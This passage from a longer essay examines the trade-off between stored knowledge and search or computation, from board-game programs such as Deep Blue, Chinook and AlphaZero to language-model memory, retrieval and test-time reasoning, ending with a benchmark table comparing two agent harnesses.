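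OpenMined's *The Bitter Lesson's Bitter Lesson* makes the related argument that imitation saves the computation needed to run evolution again. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, also rejects the comparison with animals that learn from experience. In Zvi's summary, *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, Karpathy says that animals rely on an outer loop of evolution.

Sutton replied to Patel that researchers could start with human knowledge and then switch to methods that scale, but that in practice this "has always turned out to be bad". He suspects that they get locked into the human-knowledge approach. "Always" is too strong, since, as Patel points out, AlphaGo learned from human games and still became superhuman, although AlphaZero, which started without them, became stronger. AlphaProof also started with human proofs. Silver and Sutton concede that the earlier systems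 trained in simulation never got from closed problems with precise rewards to open-ended ones.

The evidence so far therefore favours Patel's view on how to begin, at least outside games. It does not settle whether human data will eventually hold these systems back, as Sutton predicts. Sutton also does not expect every future system to learn from nothing. He told Sequoia Capital that people will copy intelligent robots and let the copies keep learning, so each copy would start with what the original had learned.

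## Knowledge against look-ahead in board games

Board games suit this dispute because a researcher can change a program's search or its knowledge, hold the other fixed, and play enough games to measure the difference. In *Unified Theories of Cognition* (1990), Allen Newell put both quantities on one diagram. The vertical axis is *preparation*, the knowledge a system has ready for immediate use, counted roughly in rules. The horizontal axis is *deliberation*, the number of situations it examines during the task. Both scales are logarithmic. Curves of equal performance slope downwards because a system can make up for less preparation with more deliberation.

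Newell placed people high up on the left, with much knowledge and little search. Herbert Simon and his colleagues estimated that a chess master knows tens of thousands of patterns. A master seldom examines more than about a hundred positions before moving. Expert systems are also on the left but lower down, with hundreds or thousands of rules and little search. Chess machines are far to the right. Hitech, which Hans Berliner's group built at Carnegie Mellon in the 1980s, examined up to about 175,000 positions a second, or some 30 million in three minutes, but had very little chess knowledge compared with a master.

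The slope of a curve shows how much search a given increase in knowledge can replace. If a program that has 1,000 rules and searches a million positions plays as well as one that has 10,000 rules and searches 10,000 positions, then a tenfold increase in knowledge makes up for a hundredfold reduction in search in that part of the diagram. Newell's curves were a sketch, and the real slopes can only be measured by experiment.

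The two axes are also not fully independent. *In Pursuit of Mind* (Laird and Rosenbloom, 1992) recounts that Newell noticed in the 1950s that only 4,000 to 5,000 different legal moves can arise in chess (a knight going from g1 to f3 is one of them). Storing them all was not feasible in 1958. Twenty years later, a chance conversation about the number led to Hitech's move generator, which holds every move in hardware and tests all of them against the position in parallel. Hitech could search so fast partly because its designers had prepared the moves in advance.

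### What one more ply is worth

Chess programmers measure look-ahead in *plies*, where one ply is a move by one side. Marsland (1991), in *Computer Chess and Search*, gives an average of about 35 moves per position, so an eight-ply search leads to 35⁸, or about 2.25 trillion, final positions. At best, alpha-beta pruning reduces these to 2 × 35⁴ − 1, or 3,001,249, and each extra ply multiplies the work by about six (the square root of 35) instead of 35.

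It achieves this only if the program examines the best move first in every position, which requires some knowledge of which moves are likely to be good. For example, programs try captures early, along with moves that worked well elsewhere in the search. Marsland and Björnsson describe another saving, the *null move*, which relies on a single fact about chess, that moving is almost always better than passing. The program pretends to pass and runs a shallower search. If its position is still good enough to rule out the line, it skips the full search. In some endgames every available move makes the player's position worse, so most programs switch the null move off there.

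At the 1980 world computer chess championship, Belle, which used special chess hardware, tied with Chaos, one of the few remaining programs that examined only selected moves. Belle won the play-off convincingly. Marsland called this perhaps the best evidence so far that deeper search more than makes up for a lack of knowledge, but the two programs differed in many other ways.

Ken Thompson, who built Belle with Joe Condon, ran a cleaner test and published it in 1982. He played versions of Belle against each other that differed only in how deeply they searched. Each additional ply added roughly 200 points on the Elo scale, the usual rating scale for chess players. On that scale, a lead of D points predicts a score of

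1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)),

so a lead of 200 points predicts 76 per cent of the points in a match. Junghanns, Schaeffer and colleagues (1997), in *Diminishing Returns for Additional Search in Chess*, put the typical score for one extra ply at about 80 per cent, which corresponds to 241 points. If a ply takes six times the work, or 2.6 doublings of speed, each doubling is worth a little over 90 points.

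That figure is probably too high for games against other opponents. Hans Berliner and three colleagues argued in *Measuring the Performance Potential of Chess Programs* (1990) that matches of this kind exaggerate the gain from depth. Both versions evaluate positions in the same way, so they misjudge the same features. If both underrate a certain pawn weakness, neither deliberately exploits it, and the deeper version wins by finding tactics one ply further ahead. A human master can exploit the weakness against either version, and the extra ply may not help.

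### Do the gains shrink?

In Othello and checkers, researchers found that each extra ply of search improved play less than the one before. Chess seemed to be an exception. In a newsgroup discussion of the evidence (Arsenault and Heinz, 1999), Heinz said that some self-play experiments with chess programs had hinted at diminishing returns while others had not.

Small matches could produce that disagreement by chance. In 20 games without draws, a program whose true score is 80 per cent could easily get anything from 62 to 98 per cent. Distinguishing a true score of 80 per cent from one of 75 per cent takes more than 500 games per match.

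Junghanns and colleagues concluded that chess does have diminishing returns, but that programs searching up to nine plies make so many errors that the effect doesn't show. A simple model makes this plausible. Suppose the side with fewer serious mistakes wins, equal numbers give a draw, and an extra ply always halves the number of mistakes. If the shallower program averages 3.2 mistakes a game and the deeper one 1.6, the deeper one scores about 76 per cent. If they average 0.2 and 0.1, the deeper one scores only 54 per cent, because most games contain no serious mistake by either side.

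*Search Versus Knowledge in Game-Playing Programs Revisited* (Junghanns and Schaeffer, 1997) covers the whole trade-off, from perfect knowledge, which makes search unnecessary, to exhaustive search, which makes heuristic knowledge unnecessary. To study the region in between, the paper introduces a measure called the "noisy oracle". An oracle is a source of correct judgements, and noise makes some of them wrong, so researchers can vary the quality of knowledge by varying the noise, without writing new rules for each game.

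Their experiments in chess, Othello and checkers supported a revised trade-off curve. They considered the apparently steady gains in chess misleading and attributed them to particular properties of chess and chess programs. If they are right, Thompson's figure of 200 points per ply is not a reliable guide to greater depths or other problems.

The rate varies within chess too. Guid and Bratko had three programs, Crafty, Rybka and Shredder, search more than 40,000 positions from grandmasters' games to increasing depths. The rate at which returns diminished depended on the value of the position and on the quality of the program's *evaluation function*, the formula that scores the positions at the end of a search. Measurements of the benefit of search therefore partly reflect the knowledge in the evaluation function.

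In August 1992 the world checkers champion, Marion Tinsley, beat the program Chinook by four wins to two in a match of up to 40 games, although Chinook searched deeply and had endgame tables. In *A Re-examination of Brute-Force Search*, Schaeffer, Lu and colleagues (1993) concluded that the brute-force techniques then in use would not be enough on their own to defeat human champions in such complex games. In 2007, however, Schaeffer's group solved checkers by computation. They combined forward search with tables of every position with ten or fewer pieces to prove that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw.

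### Fewer positions, better judged

A programmer can also use a faster machine to evaluate each position more thoroughly. *Search and Knowledge in Lines of Action* (Billings and Björnsson, 2003) compared this approach with fast search. Lines of Action is a game on a chessboard in which each player tries to connect all of their pieces into one group. Björnsson's program, YL, relied on fast search, and Billings's program, Mona, relied on a slow and sophisticated evaluation of each position. Both were among the best in the world, which suggests that quite different mixes of search and knowledge can perform equally well in this game. The paper's experiments also showed diminishing returns from deeper search.

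Winands and Björnsson, in *αβ-based Play-outs in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, changed the balance within one program for the same game. The program, MC-LOA, plays many quick simulated games from the current position and increasingly concentrates on the moves that do best in them. The old version chose most moves in these simulations by scoring a few promising candidates with an evaluation function. The new version also considered the opponent's replies, but it fully examined only seven moves and five replies to each, and checked the remaining moves only for an immediate win. The extra look-ahead reduced the program's speed from 5,100 simulations a second to 2,200.

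They played matches of 1,000 games against the old version and against MIA, until then the strongest program for the game. These are the new version's scores, with a margin of error of about three percentage points:

| Time per move | Against the old version | Against MIA |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 43.40% | 44.80% |
| 5 seconds | 52.65% | 57.60% |
| 30 seconds | 59.45% | 59.85% |

With more time, the slower program went from the weakest of the three to the strongest, while the old version scored about 50 per cent against MIA at both 5 and 30 seconds.

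A likely reason is that the average of many simulations has two kinds of error. Chance errors shrink as the number of simulations grows, but errors from consistently bad moves in the simulations remain. Suppose a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, each simulation has a chance error of about 1, and the program divides its simulations equally among 30 possible moves. Suppose bad play also adds a constant error of 0.04 in the old version and 0.03 in the new one. The old version's typical total error then falls from 0.087 after one second to 0.042 after 30 seconds, while the new version's falls from 0.121 to 0.037.

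However, the experiment does not isolate the effect of knowledge, because both versions used MIA's evaluation function and the new one applied it through a small additional search. Winands and Björnsson showed that improving the simulations can help more than doubling their number, but not how much of the improvement came from added knowledge. Searching one ply deeper inside the simulations weakened the program drastically. The new version was also only slightly better at tactics. It solved 391 of 488 endgame puzzles, compared with 388 for the old version, and took almost 20 per cent longer on those that both solved. Winands and Björnsson attributed the new version's strength to better positional play earlier in the game.

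They expected faster hardware to favour the better-informed version even more. This runs against the simple reading of Sutton's lesson, in which computation makes expert knowledge less valuable. Here, careful judgement took time, and it helped only once extra computation had made up for that time.

The knowledge need not come from experts, though. Buro's *Improving Heuristic Mini-Max Search by Supervised Learning* describes Logistello, an Othello program that beat the human world champion 6–0 in 1997. Its evaluation function combined simple yes-or-no features of the board into patterns, each with a weight fitted to data, so the programmer had much less to decide. Logistello also used ProbCut, a selective search method that predicts the result of a deep search from a shallow one and skips lines unlikely to matter.

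AlphaZero went much further in the same direction. In its 2018 match against Stockfish, it examined about 60,000 chess positions a second and Stockfish about 60 million, yet it won 155 of 1,000 games and lost six. On Newell's diagram, it had a thousandth of Stockfish's deliberation. But AlphaZero ran on specialised processors, and evaluating one position with its network takes vastly more arithmetic than evaluating one with the Stockfish of the time, so examining fewer positions did not mean performing fewer operations.

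### How Deep Blue divided its work

Marsland recalls that in 1984 a panel of computer-chess experts tried to predict when a computer would become the undisputed expert at chess. Monty Newborn said it would take five years. Marsland said "never, or not until the limits on human skill are known". In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ points to 2½.

Marsland and Björnsson write that Deep Blue had 256 to 512 special processors and searched 50 to 100 billion positions per move. Its builders, Murray Campbell, Joseph Hoane and Feng-hsiung Hsu, later reported 480 chess chips and an average of about 126 million positions a second in the match, or about 23 billion in three minutes. According to their paper *Deep Blue* (2002), general-purpose processors searched the first plies in software, which could follow forcing lines further than other lines. They then passed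 the resulting positions to the chips, which searched the last few plies in a simpler way and evaluated the results.

The evaluation function had about 8,000 features, covering such things as open files for the rooks and the safety of the king. Each chip first computed a quick approximate score, based mainly on the pieces and their squares, then computed the slower features only if that score was close enough to the scores under consideration for them to make a difference. Minton's condition for useful knowledge applies to each position, since a detailed evaluation is worth its time only when it could change the choice of move. Because the chip computed many features in parallel, adding more required extra circuits more than extra time.

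The designers said they had concentrated on improving the machine's knowledge for the 1997 rematch. Grandmasters helped prepare an opening book of about 4,000 positions, and the program could also consult statistics from 700,000 games and a set of endgame tables. This knowledge was still crude compared with a master's. Marsland and Björnsson note that the chess programs of the period measured mobility and pawn structure but did not account for long-term planning or how pieces work together, and that deep search partly made up for this.

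Sutton can fairly cite Deep Blue as a triumph of massive search, but its match against Kasparov does not show how much of the win came from the speed of its chips and how much from the 8,000 features in their evaluation function. Finding out would have required Kasparov to play an equally fast machine with a simpler evaluation function.

### Exchanging training for search in Hex

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), Andy Jones directly measured the trade-off between training and search in Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing stones and each tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. Jones used AlphaZero's method to train networks of many sizes on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9 cells. He saved copies of the networks at different stages of training and had them play with different amounts of search.

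Increasing training compute tenfold reduced the test-time compute needed for the same playing strength by a factor of about 15. This stopped once the search had shrunk to a single position, because it could not shrink any further. On a diagram like Newell's, with training compute on the preparation axis, Jones's curves of equal performance are roughly straight lines. Along each line, the compute per move *t* is proportional to 1/A^1.2, where A is the training compute.

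One can work out the cheapest way to reach a given strength from this. For *n* moves, the total is A + nt, and it is lowest when

A = 1.2nt,

so about 55 per cent of all the operations should go to training. If the program has to play ten times as many moves, the best amount of training rises by a factor of only about 2.9, and the search for each move falls to about two-sevenths of what it was. A program that will play only a few games should have less training and search more.

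This exchange rate is specific to small Hex boards and one training method. Jones also found that adding one to the board's width multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by about seven, so larger boards soon cancel out gains in efficiency. What training stores in the network comes from games the program played by searching, so the network's knowledge is also a product of computation.

### New programs on old machines

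Schaeffer (2001), in *A Gamut of Games*, attributed half a century of progress in game programs to a better understanding of the problems, new algorithms and large advances in hardware. Running a modern program on an old machine separates the contribution of hardware from that of the other two. In *Measuring Hardware Overhang*, Michael Hippke (2020) slowed down Stockfish 8, a program from 2016, to estimate how strong it would be on earlier computers. He found that it would have played at about Kasparov's level on a 486 desktop from 1994. Better software had therefore reduced the computing power needed to play at that level by a factor of at least a hundred. With that software, a home computer could have beaten the world champion before IBM finished Deep Blue.

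Tests of older programs on newer machines measure the contribution of hardware. Katja Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013) used chess ratings from such tests, along with results from five other fields, and found that across the six, better algorithms had brought gains roughly 50 to 100 per cent as large as those from better hardware. The gains from algorithms and hardware also depend on each other, because a program designed for a slow machine may not be able to make good use of a fast one.

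Human insight accounts for only part of the software's contribution. People wrote Stockfish 8's evaluation function by hand, but its developers tested proposed changes in enormous numbers of games on volunteers' computers and kept those that won more often. No laboratory in 1994 could have run those tests, so a 486 running Stockfish 8 benefits from computation done 20 years after the machine was built. In 2020 the developers replaced most of the hand-written evaluation with a small neural network. The program then examined fewer positions per second but played considerably better.

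### What strong players know

Chess players' memory provides the best-known evidence that human skill depends on stored knowledge. In *Perception in Chess* (1973), William Chase and Herbert Simon showed positions from real games to a master, a good club player and a beginner for five seconds. The master put about 16 pieces back on the correct squares, the club player eight and the beginner four. With pieces placed at random, the master did no better than the others. Chase and Simon concluded that the master recognised familiar groups of pieces and did not have an exceptional general memory.

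Fernand Gobet and Simon corrected the second result in 1996, after reviewing later experiments and finding that strong players usually keep a small advantage even with random positions. The correction supports the theory, because some familiar groups turn up in random positions by chance, and a player who knows 50,000 of them will come across one more often than a player who knows 1,000.

But remembering a position is different from choosing a good move in it. Comparing fast games with slow ones is a more direct test, because a fast game leaves less time to look ahead. In *The Effects of Speed on Skilled Chess Performance* (2004), Bruce Burns studied tournaments of *blitz*, in which each player has five minutes for the whole game. He reported that blitz results accounted for up to 81 per cent of the variation in players' ordinary ratings, although the players had less than 5 per cent of the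 normal time.

This shows that whatever makes some players better than others works quickly, but not that slow thinking adds little. If every player were 300 points weaker in blitz, the ranking would stay the same and blitz results would account for all of the variation between players, yet the extra time in slower games would still add 300 points to everyone's strength. Stronger players may also look ahead faster, in which case blitz tests their search as well as their knowledge.

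Christopher Chabris and Eliot Hearst (2003) used a chess program to find the blunders that 23 grandmasters made in hundreds of rapid and slow games. The same players made substantially more and larger blunders in the rapid games, so even at that level knowledge had not replaced deliberation.

Researchers long disagreed about whether experts also look further ahead than novices, partly because chess is too complicated to infer a person's search from their moves. *Expertise Increases Planning Depth in Human Gameplay*, by Bas van Opheusden and colleagues (2023), used a simpler game in which players try to get four pieces in a row on a board of four by nine squares. The researchers fitted people's moves with a model that searches ahead using a simple evaluation function and sometimes overlooks features of the board. They checked the model against response times and eye movements, then used it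 to estimate how far ahead each person planned. Planning depth increased with expertise, both in the laboratory and in a very large set of games from a mobile app. Experts also remembered the features of a board more accurately.

The two findings are consistent because knowing which moves to ignore lets both people and programs search more deeply. Somebody who can examine 100 positions can look less than 1.5 plies ahead when considering 30 moves at each turn, but a little over four plies ahead when considering only three. A person who plans more deeply may therefore be doing no more computation than a beginner. The model estimates depth from moves, so its estimates alone don't show how much of the increase comes from better selection and how much from faster thinking.

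### Where the rules are not given

A chess program can compute exactly what position each move produces. Most planners rely on a model of the world that is sometimes wrong, and its errors compound as the planner looks further ahead, as they did for the earlier rule that was right 95 per cent of the time at each step. More computation lets a planner examine more plans but doesn't make its model more accurate. Returns to computation should therefore diminish earlier than in games, and knowledge that improves the model should be worth more.

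Performance in games also has a ceiling. Once a program almost never loses to a perfect opponent, neither more knowledge nor more search can improve its results much, which explains some of the diminishing returns in checkers and Othello. A problem such as designing a cheaper battery has no comparable limit within reach, so the diminishing returns in these games are a poor reason to expect the same there.

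The importance of the evaluation function, however, should carry over, because its errors inflate the best score more as the search gets larger. Suppose a system scores a number of equally good options, and each score contains a random error. The option with the highest score tends to be one that the system has overrated. With 30 options, the highest score is too high by about two standard deviations on average, and with 1,000 by more than three. Chess programs face this problem too, but searching a few more plies often exposes the mistake, and the program can play another million games to correct its evaluation function. A chemist who uses a faulty formula to rank a million candidate drugs has to make and test the top candidate to discover the error.

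## Stored knowledge and thinking time in language models

The designers of a chess program can improve its judgement of each position or let it search more positions. The designers of a language-model system can store knowledge in the model's parameters, keep it in an external store that the system consults when needed, or use more test-time compute by letting the model reason for longer on each problem.

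Two standard approximations give the computation needed to train and to run a language model in the same unit, arithmetic operations. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of text, and running the model takes about two per parameter for each token it reads or writes. A model with 7 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens therefore needs about 4.2 × 10²² operations to train, and about 14 billion for each token it later reads or writes.

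Storing knowledge in a model's parameters takes computation during training, before anyone uses the model. In an ordinary network, though, every parameter also takes part in producing every token, whether or not what it stores is relevant. Somebody has to build and index an external store, and the model has to read whatever the system retrieves from it. For this model, a thousand tokens take 14 trillion operations whether they are retrieved text or reasoning, but the model can read retrieved text all at once, while it has to write reasoning one token at a time. Training the model takes as many operations as three billion such pieces of reasoning, so storing knowledge in parameters is worth the computation only if many users share it.

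### Counting what parameters hold

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained networks on invented biographies, so they knew exactly how much there was to learn. Each person has a birth date (one of 67,200), a birth city (200), a university (300), a major (100), an employer (263) and a pronoun (2), all chosen at random. Apart from the name, describing one person takes

log₂(67,200 × 200 × 300 × 100 × 263 × 2) ≈ 47.6 bits.

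A model can store part of a fact. If it has stored nothing about where somebody studied, the best it can do is give each of 300 universities an equal probability, which leaves 8.2 bits missing. If it gives the right university a probability of one half, only one bit is missing, so it has stored the other 7.2.

Networks of many sizes and designs stored about two bits per parameter when training presented each fact 1,000 times. With 100 presentations, the main design stored one bit per parameter. The facts about one person therefore take up about 24 parameters in the first case and 48 in the second. Training compute grows with the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so a model twice as large, trained on each fact a tenth as often, stores the same facts using a fifth of the training compute. However, the larger model needs twice as many operations for every token it processes or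 generates.

Allen-Zhu and Li also tested *mixture-of-experts* networks, which contain many small subnetworks, called experts, and run only a few of them for each token. A network with 32 experts used 8.8 per cent of its parameters at a time, yet its capacity was lower than an ordinary network's by a factor of only 1.3, so it could hold nearly nine times as much per parameter in use. This bears directly on the dispute because it shows that how much a model can store depends mainly on its total size, while how much it computes depends on the part that runs.

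The second result is about organisation. When seven-eighths of the training text was junk and each useful fact appeared 100 times, the model's capacity for useful facts fell by a factor of 20. Putting a special marker in front of the useful text reduced the loss to a factor of two. With the marker, the model kept ten times as much, though the facts and the number of presentations were the same.

More recent measurements disagree about how many bits a model can store per parameter. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained models on random sequences, which have no patterns to generalise from, and found a limit of about 3.6 bits per parameter. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports 0.78 for small networks trained to memorise random labels. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measured adapters, small sets of extra parameters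 that developers train while leaving the original model unchanged. It found 2.00 bits per parameter on one 1.5-billion-parameter model and treats this as a lower bound.

Much of the disagreement may come from the method of counting. *Linger and Lose* (2026) applied two methods to the same models. Morris and colleagues' method gave 2.5 to 3.3 bits per parameter at ordinary precision, 1.55 to 2.13 times as much as the paper's own method. That difference is large enough to account for the gap between 2 and 3.6. These experiments also used small models, so applying their figures to the largest models is an extrapolation. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) makes this extrapolation in reverse, estimating a closed model's parameter count from the facts it can recall.

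More computation does not seem to increase how much knowledge a model can store. A *looped* model passes each token through the same layers several times, which adds operations without adding parameters. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) attributes the advantage of these models to better use of what they know rather than greater capacity.

### A lookup table inside the model

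A network often does a lot of computing to recover something it could look up. Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, a paper from Peking University and DeepSeek, cite an analysis of how a language model processes "Diana, Princess of Wales". In the first layers, the representation of the last word stands for a country. By the fourth it stands for a title, and only at the sixth does it stand for Diana herself. Their module, Engram, gives the model a table for such phrases. Suppose the model has just read "Princess of Wales":

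1. Engram replaces each token with a standard form, so that "Apple" and "apple" count as the same. This shrinks a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens by 23 per cent.
2. It takes the last two tokens and the last three as keys. If each word is one token, these are "of Wales" and "Princess of Wales".
3. A fixed formula, called a hash function, turns each key into a row number. There are far more possible phrases than rows, so unrelated phrases sometimes share one. Engram therefore uses eight formulas and eight tables for each length of key, because two phrases that share a row in one table are unlikely to share rows in the others.
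4. Each row holds a vector that the model learned in training. Engram joins the 16 vectors into one.
5. A *gate* compares this vector with the model's current representation of the text and produces a number between 0 and 1. Engram multiplies the retrieved information by this number and adds the result to the representation.

In the terms of the earlier sections, the hash makes the match cost constant, since the system computes a row number in the same time whether the table has a thousand rows or a billion. The gate serves as an applicability condition, but only after the lookup. This speed depends on using the exact wording as the key, so "Charles's first wife" leads to different rows from "Princess of Wales", and the rest of the network has to connect the two.

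Because the row numbers depend only on the text, the computer can fetch the rows from ordinary memory before the model uses them. Cheng and colleagues attached a table of 100 billion parameters to a model with 8 billion, and the model produced tokens only 2.8 per cent more slowly.

### Dividing a fixed budget

To find out what share of a model's parameters should go to the table, Cheng and colleagues fixed the total number of parameters and the number used for each token, which sets the amount of computation. The remaining parameters, which are idle for any given token, can go to more experts or more rows in the table. The researchers tried different divisions in models with about 5.7 and 9.9 billion parameters.

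Both models did best when the table had 20 to 25 per cent of the idle parameters. In the larger model, this reduced the *loss*, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 1.7248 to 1.7109. With about 60 per cent in the table, the model did as well as one with no table, and beyond that it did worse, because too few experts remained to do the computing.

They then trained larger models, all on the same 262 billion tokens and all using 3.8 billion parameters for each token. The first two columns of scores compare models with 26.7 billion parameters in total. The last model has a bigger table and 39.5 billion parameters in total.

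| Test | Experts only | With table | With larger table |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia questions) | 48.8 | 50.7 | 51.8 |
| PopQA (facts, many of them obscure) | 19.2 | 19.4 | 21.2 |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 57.4 | 60.4 | 60.6 |
| BBH (varied reasoning problems) | 50.9 | 55.9 | 57.5 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 28.3 | 30.7 | 30.6 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 37.8 | 40.8 | 38.4 |

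When models of equal size are compared, adding a table of phrases improves results on reasoning problems more than on either test of factual recall. Cheng and colleagues explain that the table does work some layers would otherwise do, which leaves more layers for reasoning. The representations at layer 5 of the model with a table most resembled those at about layer 12 of the model without one.

When Cheng and colleagues switched the table off in a trained model, it kept only 29 per cent of its TriviaQA score but 93 per cent of its score on a reading comprehension test. The model evidently relied on the table for facts. Yet the table had raised the TriviaQA score by less than two points, so most of those facts must have moved there from the experts. Switching off a part present throughout training also exaggerates its importance, as they acknowledge, because the rest of the network never learned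 to work without it.

### Later tests of the table

Alibaba's Qwen team repeated the budget experiment in *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026). The loss was again lowest with a quarter of the parameters in tables, at 1.197 compared with 1.202 without them. But test scores did not clearly improve, as MMLU fell from 68.25 to 67.71 and MATH rose from 46.02 to 46.56. One possible reason is that Qwen trained its models on 300 tokens for each parameter in use, while Cheng and colleagues' large models had about 69. With more training, the experts may learn the common phrases well enough that the tables add little.

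Adding tables without removing experts worked better. It raised the average score on nine tests from 45.4 to 47.9, with hardly any extra computation per token. Making the tables larger kept reducing the loss and improved the results on Chinese tests, but the MATH score fell from 37.4 with the smallest tables to 35.3 with the largest. Qwen's finished model has 51 billion parameters in tables and 125 billion in the main network. Together, the two sets of experiments support the claim that tables can store additional knowledge with little extra computation. They give weaker support to the claim that tables use a fixed number of parameters better than experts do.

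*Think Twice* (2026) describes a third group of models, Logos and Praxis, which had the same kind of memory but learned to make almost no use of it. After training, the gate's average opening never exceeded 0.0141 in either model. Removing the memory made almost no difference, so the released versions leave it out, which reduces Logos from 24.35 to 20.80 gigabytes. The paper's explanation is that earlier layers already combined neighbouring tokens, so the lookup mostly added noise. Whether stored knowledge is worth the space it takes up therefore depends on what the rest of the system can already compute easily.

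Whether such a memory helps also depends on the input. *Let the Gate Decide* (2026) cites work in which the memory helped with some scientific questions and hurt with others, so the system did better when it selected which questions to send to the memory.

### Retrieval from documents

A store of ordinary documents can hold much more than short phrases, and people can change it without retraining the model. Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, measured how well such a store substitutes for training. They trained models with 30 million to 3 billion parameters on up to 100 billion tokens from one collection of web text. For each test question, they then used embeddings to retrieve five passages from a separate part of the same collection.

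Most of the benefit came from a small store. With one token of stored text for each model parameter, the system typically achieved 91 per cent of the largest gain observed, and stores up to 20 times that size added little. Retrieval may limit the gain, since a system that always reads five passages benefits from a larger store only when it finds better passages there. Singh and colleagues found that better-targeted queries helped on tests that need a lot of knowledge.

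They also let the larger models retrieve documents that the models had already processed in training, which preserved 72 to 92 per cent of the gain. Much of the value of retrieval therefore comes from making old information available at the right moment, as the 1979 note would predict of better organisation. But a model does not necessarily store the text it processes. At two bits per parameter, a model with 3 billion parameters can hold 6 billion bits, and it may retain almost nothing of facts that appeared only a few times in training. For those facts, retrieval adds knowledge that the model does not have.

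*Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time is a Compute Multiplier* (Fang, Voice and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that a model benefits from consulting its training data again, and expressed the benefit as a multiple of training compute.

Singh and colleagues express the trade-off between training and retrieval in tokens. Until a model has had about five tokens of training text per parameter, more training helps more than a retrieval store does. After that, each stored token replaces several tokens of training. The trade-off is different in operations, because training happens once and retrieval adds text to every question. Suppose a store saves a model with a billion parameters 10 billion tokens of training, or 6 × 10¹⁹ operations, but adds 1,000 tokens to each question, or 2 × 10¹² operations. After 30 million questions, the added operations equal the saving, before counting the work of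 building and searching the store.

Retrieval raised the probability of the correct answer most in small models with little training, but it improved accuracy on multiple-choice tests most in larger models with more training. In a small model, retrieval may raise the probability of wrong answers as well as the right one, which doesn't improve accuracy if a wrong answer still ranks first.

### A larger model or a longer think

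*Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell et al., 2024) is the best-known comparison between model size and thinking time. Snell and colleagues gave a language model mathematics problems and let it either revise its answers or search among possible solutions using a second model that scored the steps. Choosing the method to suit the problem's difficulty made the extra computation more than four times as efficient as generating many answers and keeping the best.

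They then compared the model with one about 14 times as large, allowing each the same total number of operations. Since the larger model also takes more training, the smaller one gets a generous allowance. If the larger model has M times the parameters, both train on P tokens, and the larger one handles U tokens over its working life, the smaller one can handle *k* times as many, where

k = M + 3(M − 1)P/U.

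If M = 14 and the models process as many tokens in use as in training, the smaller model can use 53 tokens for every one the larger model uses. If they process ten times as many tokens in use as in training, the smaller model can use only about 18. Heavy use therefore favours putting more computation into training, as it did in Jones's experiments with Hex.

Extra thinking could make the smaller model better than the larger one on problems it already solved some of the time. On the hardest problems, extra thinking helped little and the larger model did better. This is expected from the formula for repeated tries, because more attempts help little when each has almost no chance of success. The exact exchange rate is specific to the models of 2024, before laboratories began using large-scale reinforcement learning to teach models to reason at length.

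### Thinking about facts

A model can derive the answer to a mathematics problem by reasoning from rules it has stored, but few facts about a person's life follow from others. In the biography example, a model that has stored nothing about where somebody studied lacks 8.2 bits of information, which further reasoning cannot supply. It also has no way to check its guess.

In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, Zhao and colleagues (2025) varied how long 14 reasoning models thought while answering three sets of questions that require a lot of knowledge. The models had no access to outside sources. For most of them, thinking longer did not consistently make the answers more accurate.

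Other researchers have found that thinking does help with facts the model holds but cannot immediately produce. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, used simple questions that need no chain of deductions. With reasoning turned on, the models gave correct answers that they otherwise almost never gave. One cause seems to be that additional tokens give the network more computation before it has to answer, whatever those tokens contain. The other is that related facts act as reminders, so a model that cannot name the winner of a prize in 1998 may succeed after listing the winners from the years around it. However, when the model invented facts along the way, its final answer was also more likely to be false.

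According to *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), 10 to 20 per cent of the facts in the leading models it examined are accessible only through thinking. With reasoning on, a larger share of the answers to the same question was correct, which suggests that the model was finding the fact rather than just giving more varied answers, one of which was right by luck. The gains were largest where direct recall was weakest.

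These results are compatible with those of Zhao and colleagues if most of the benefit comes from the first stretch of thinking. A few hundred tokens may be enough for the model to recall a stored fact. Some thinking would then produce a gain over none, but extending already long thinking would add little.

Models also have to learn this kind of search. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) tested four reasoning models on trivia and similar questions, and concluded that their default reasoning does not give the best recall. Reinforcement learning on questions with known answers improved their access to stored knowledge. In the 1979 terms, this training refines the conditions under which a piece of knowledge is retrieved.

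### One model with two kinds of memory

During a long task, a model produces knowledge that it will need later. The *harness*, the software that passes information between the model and the task, controls what happens to that knowledge. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compared two harnesses on the same model.

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions. The player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things, and the score depends on how many actions it takes compared with people. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own tools for managing context. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and it condenses the conversation when it becomes long. Here are the scores and the total costs, to the nearest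 thousand dollars, at each setting for how much the model reasons:

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
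| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

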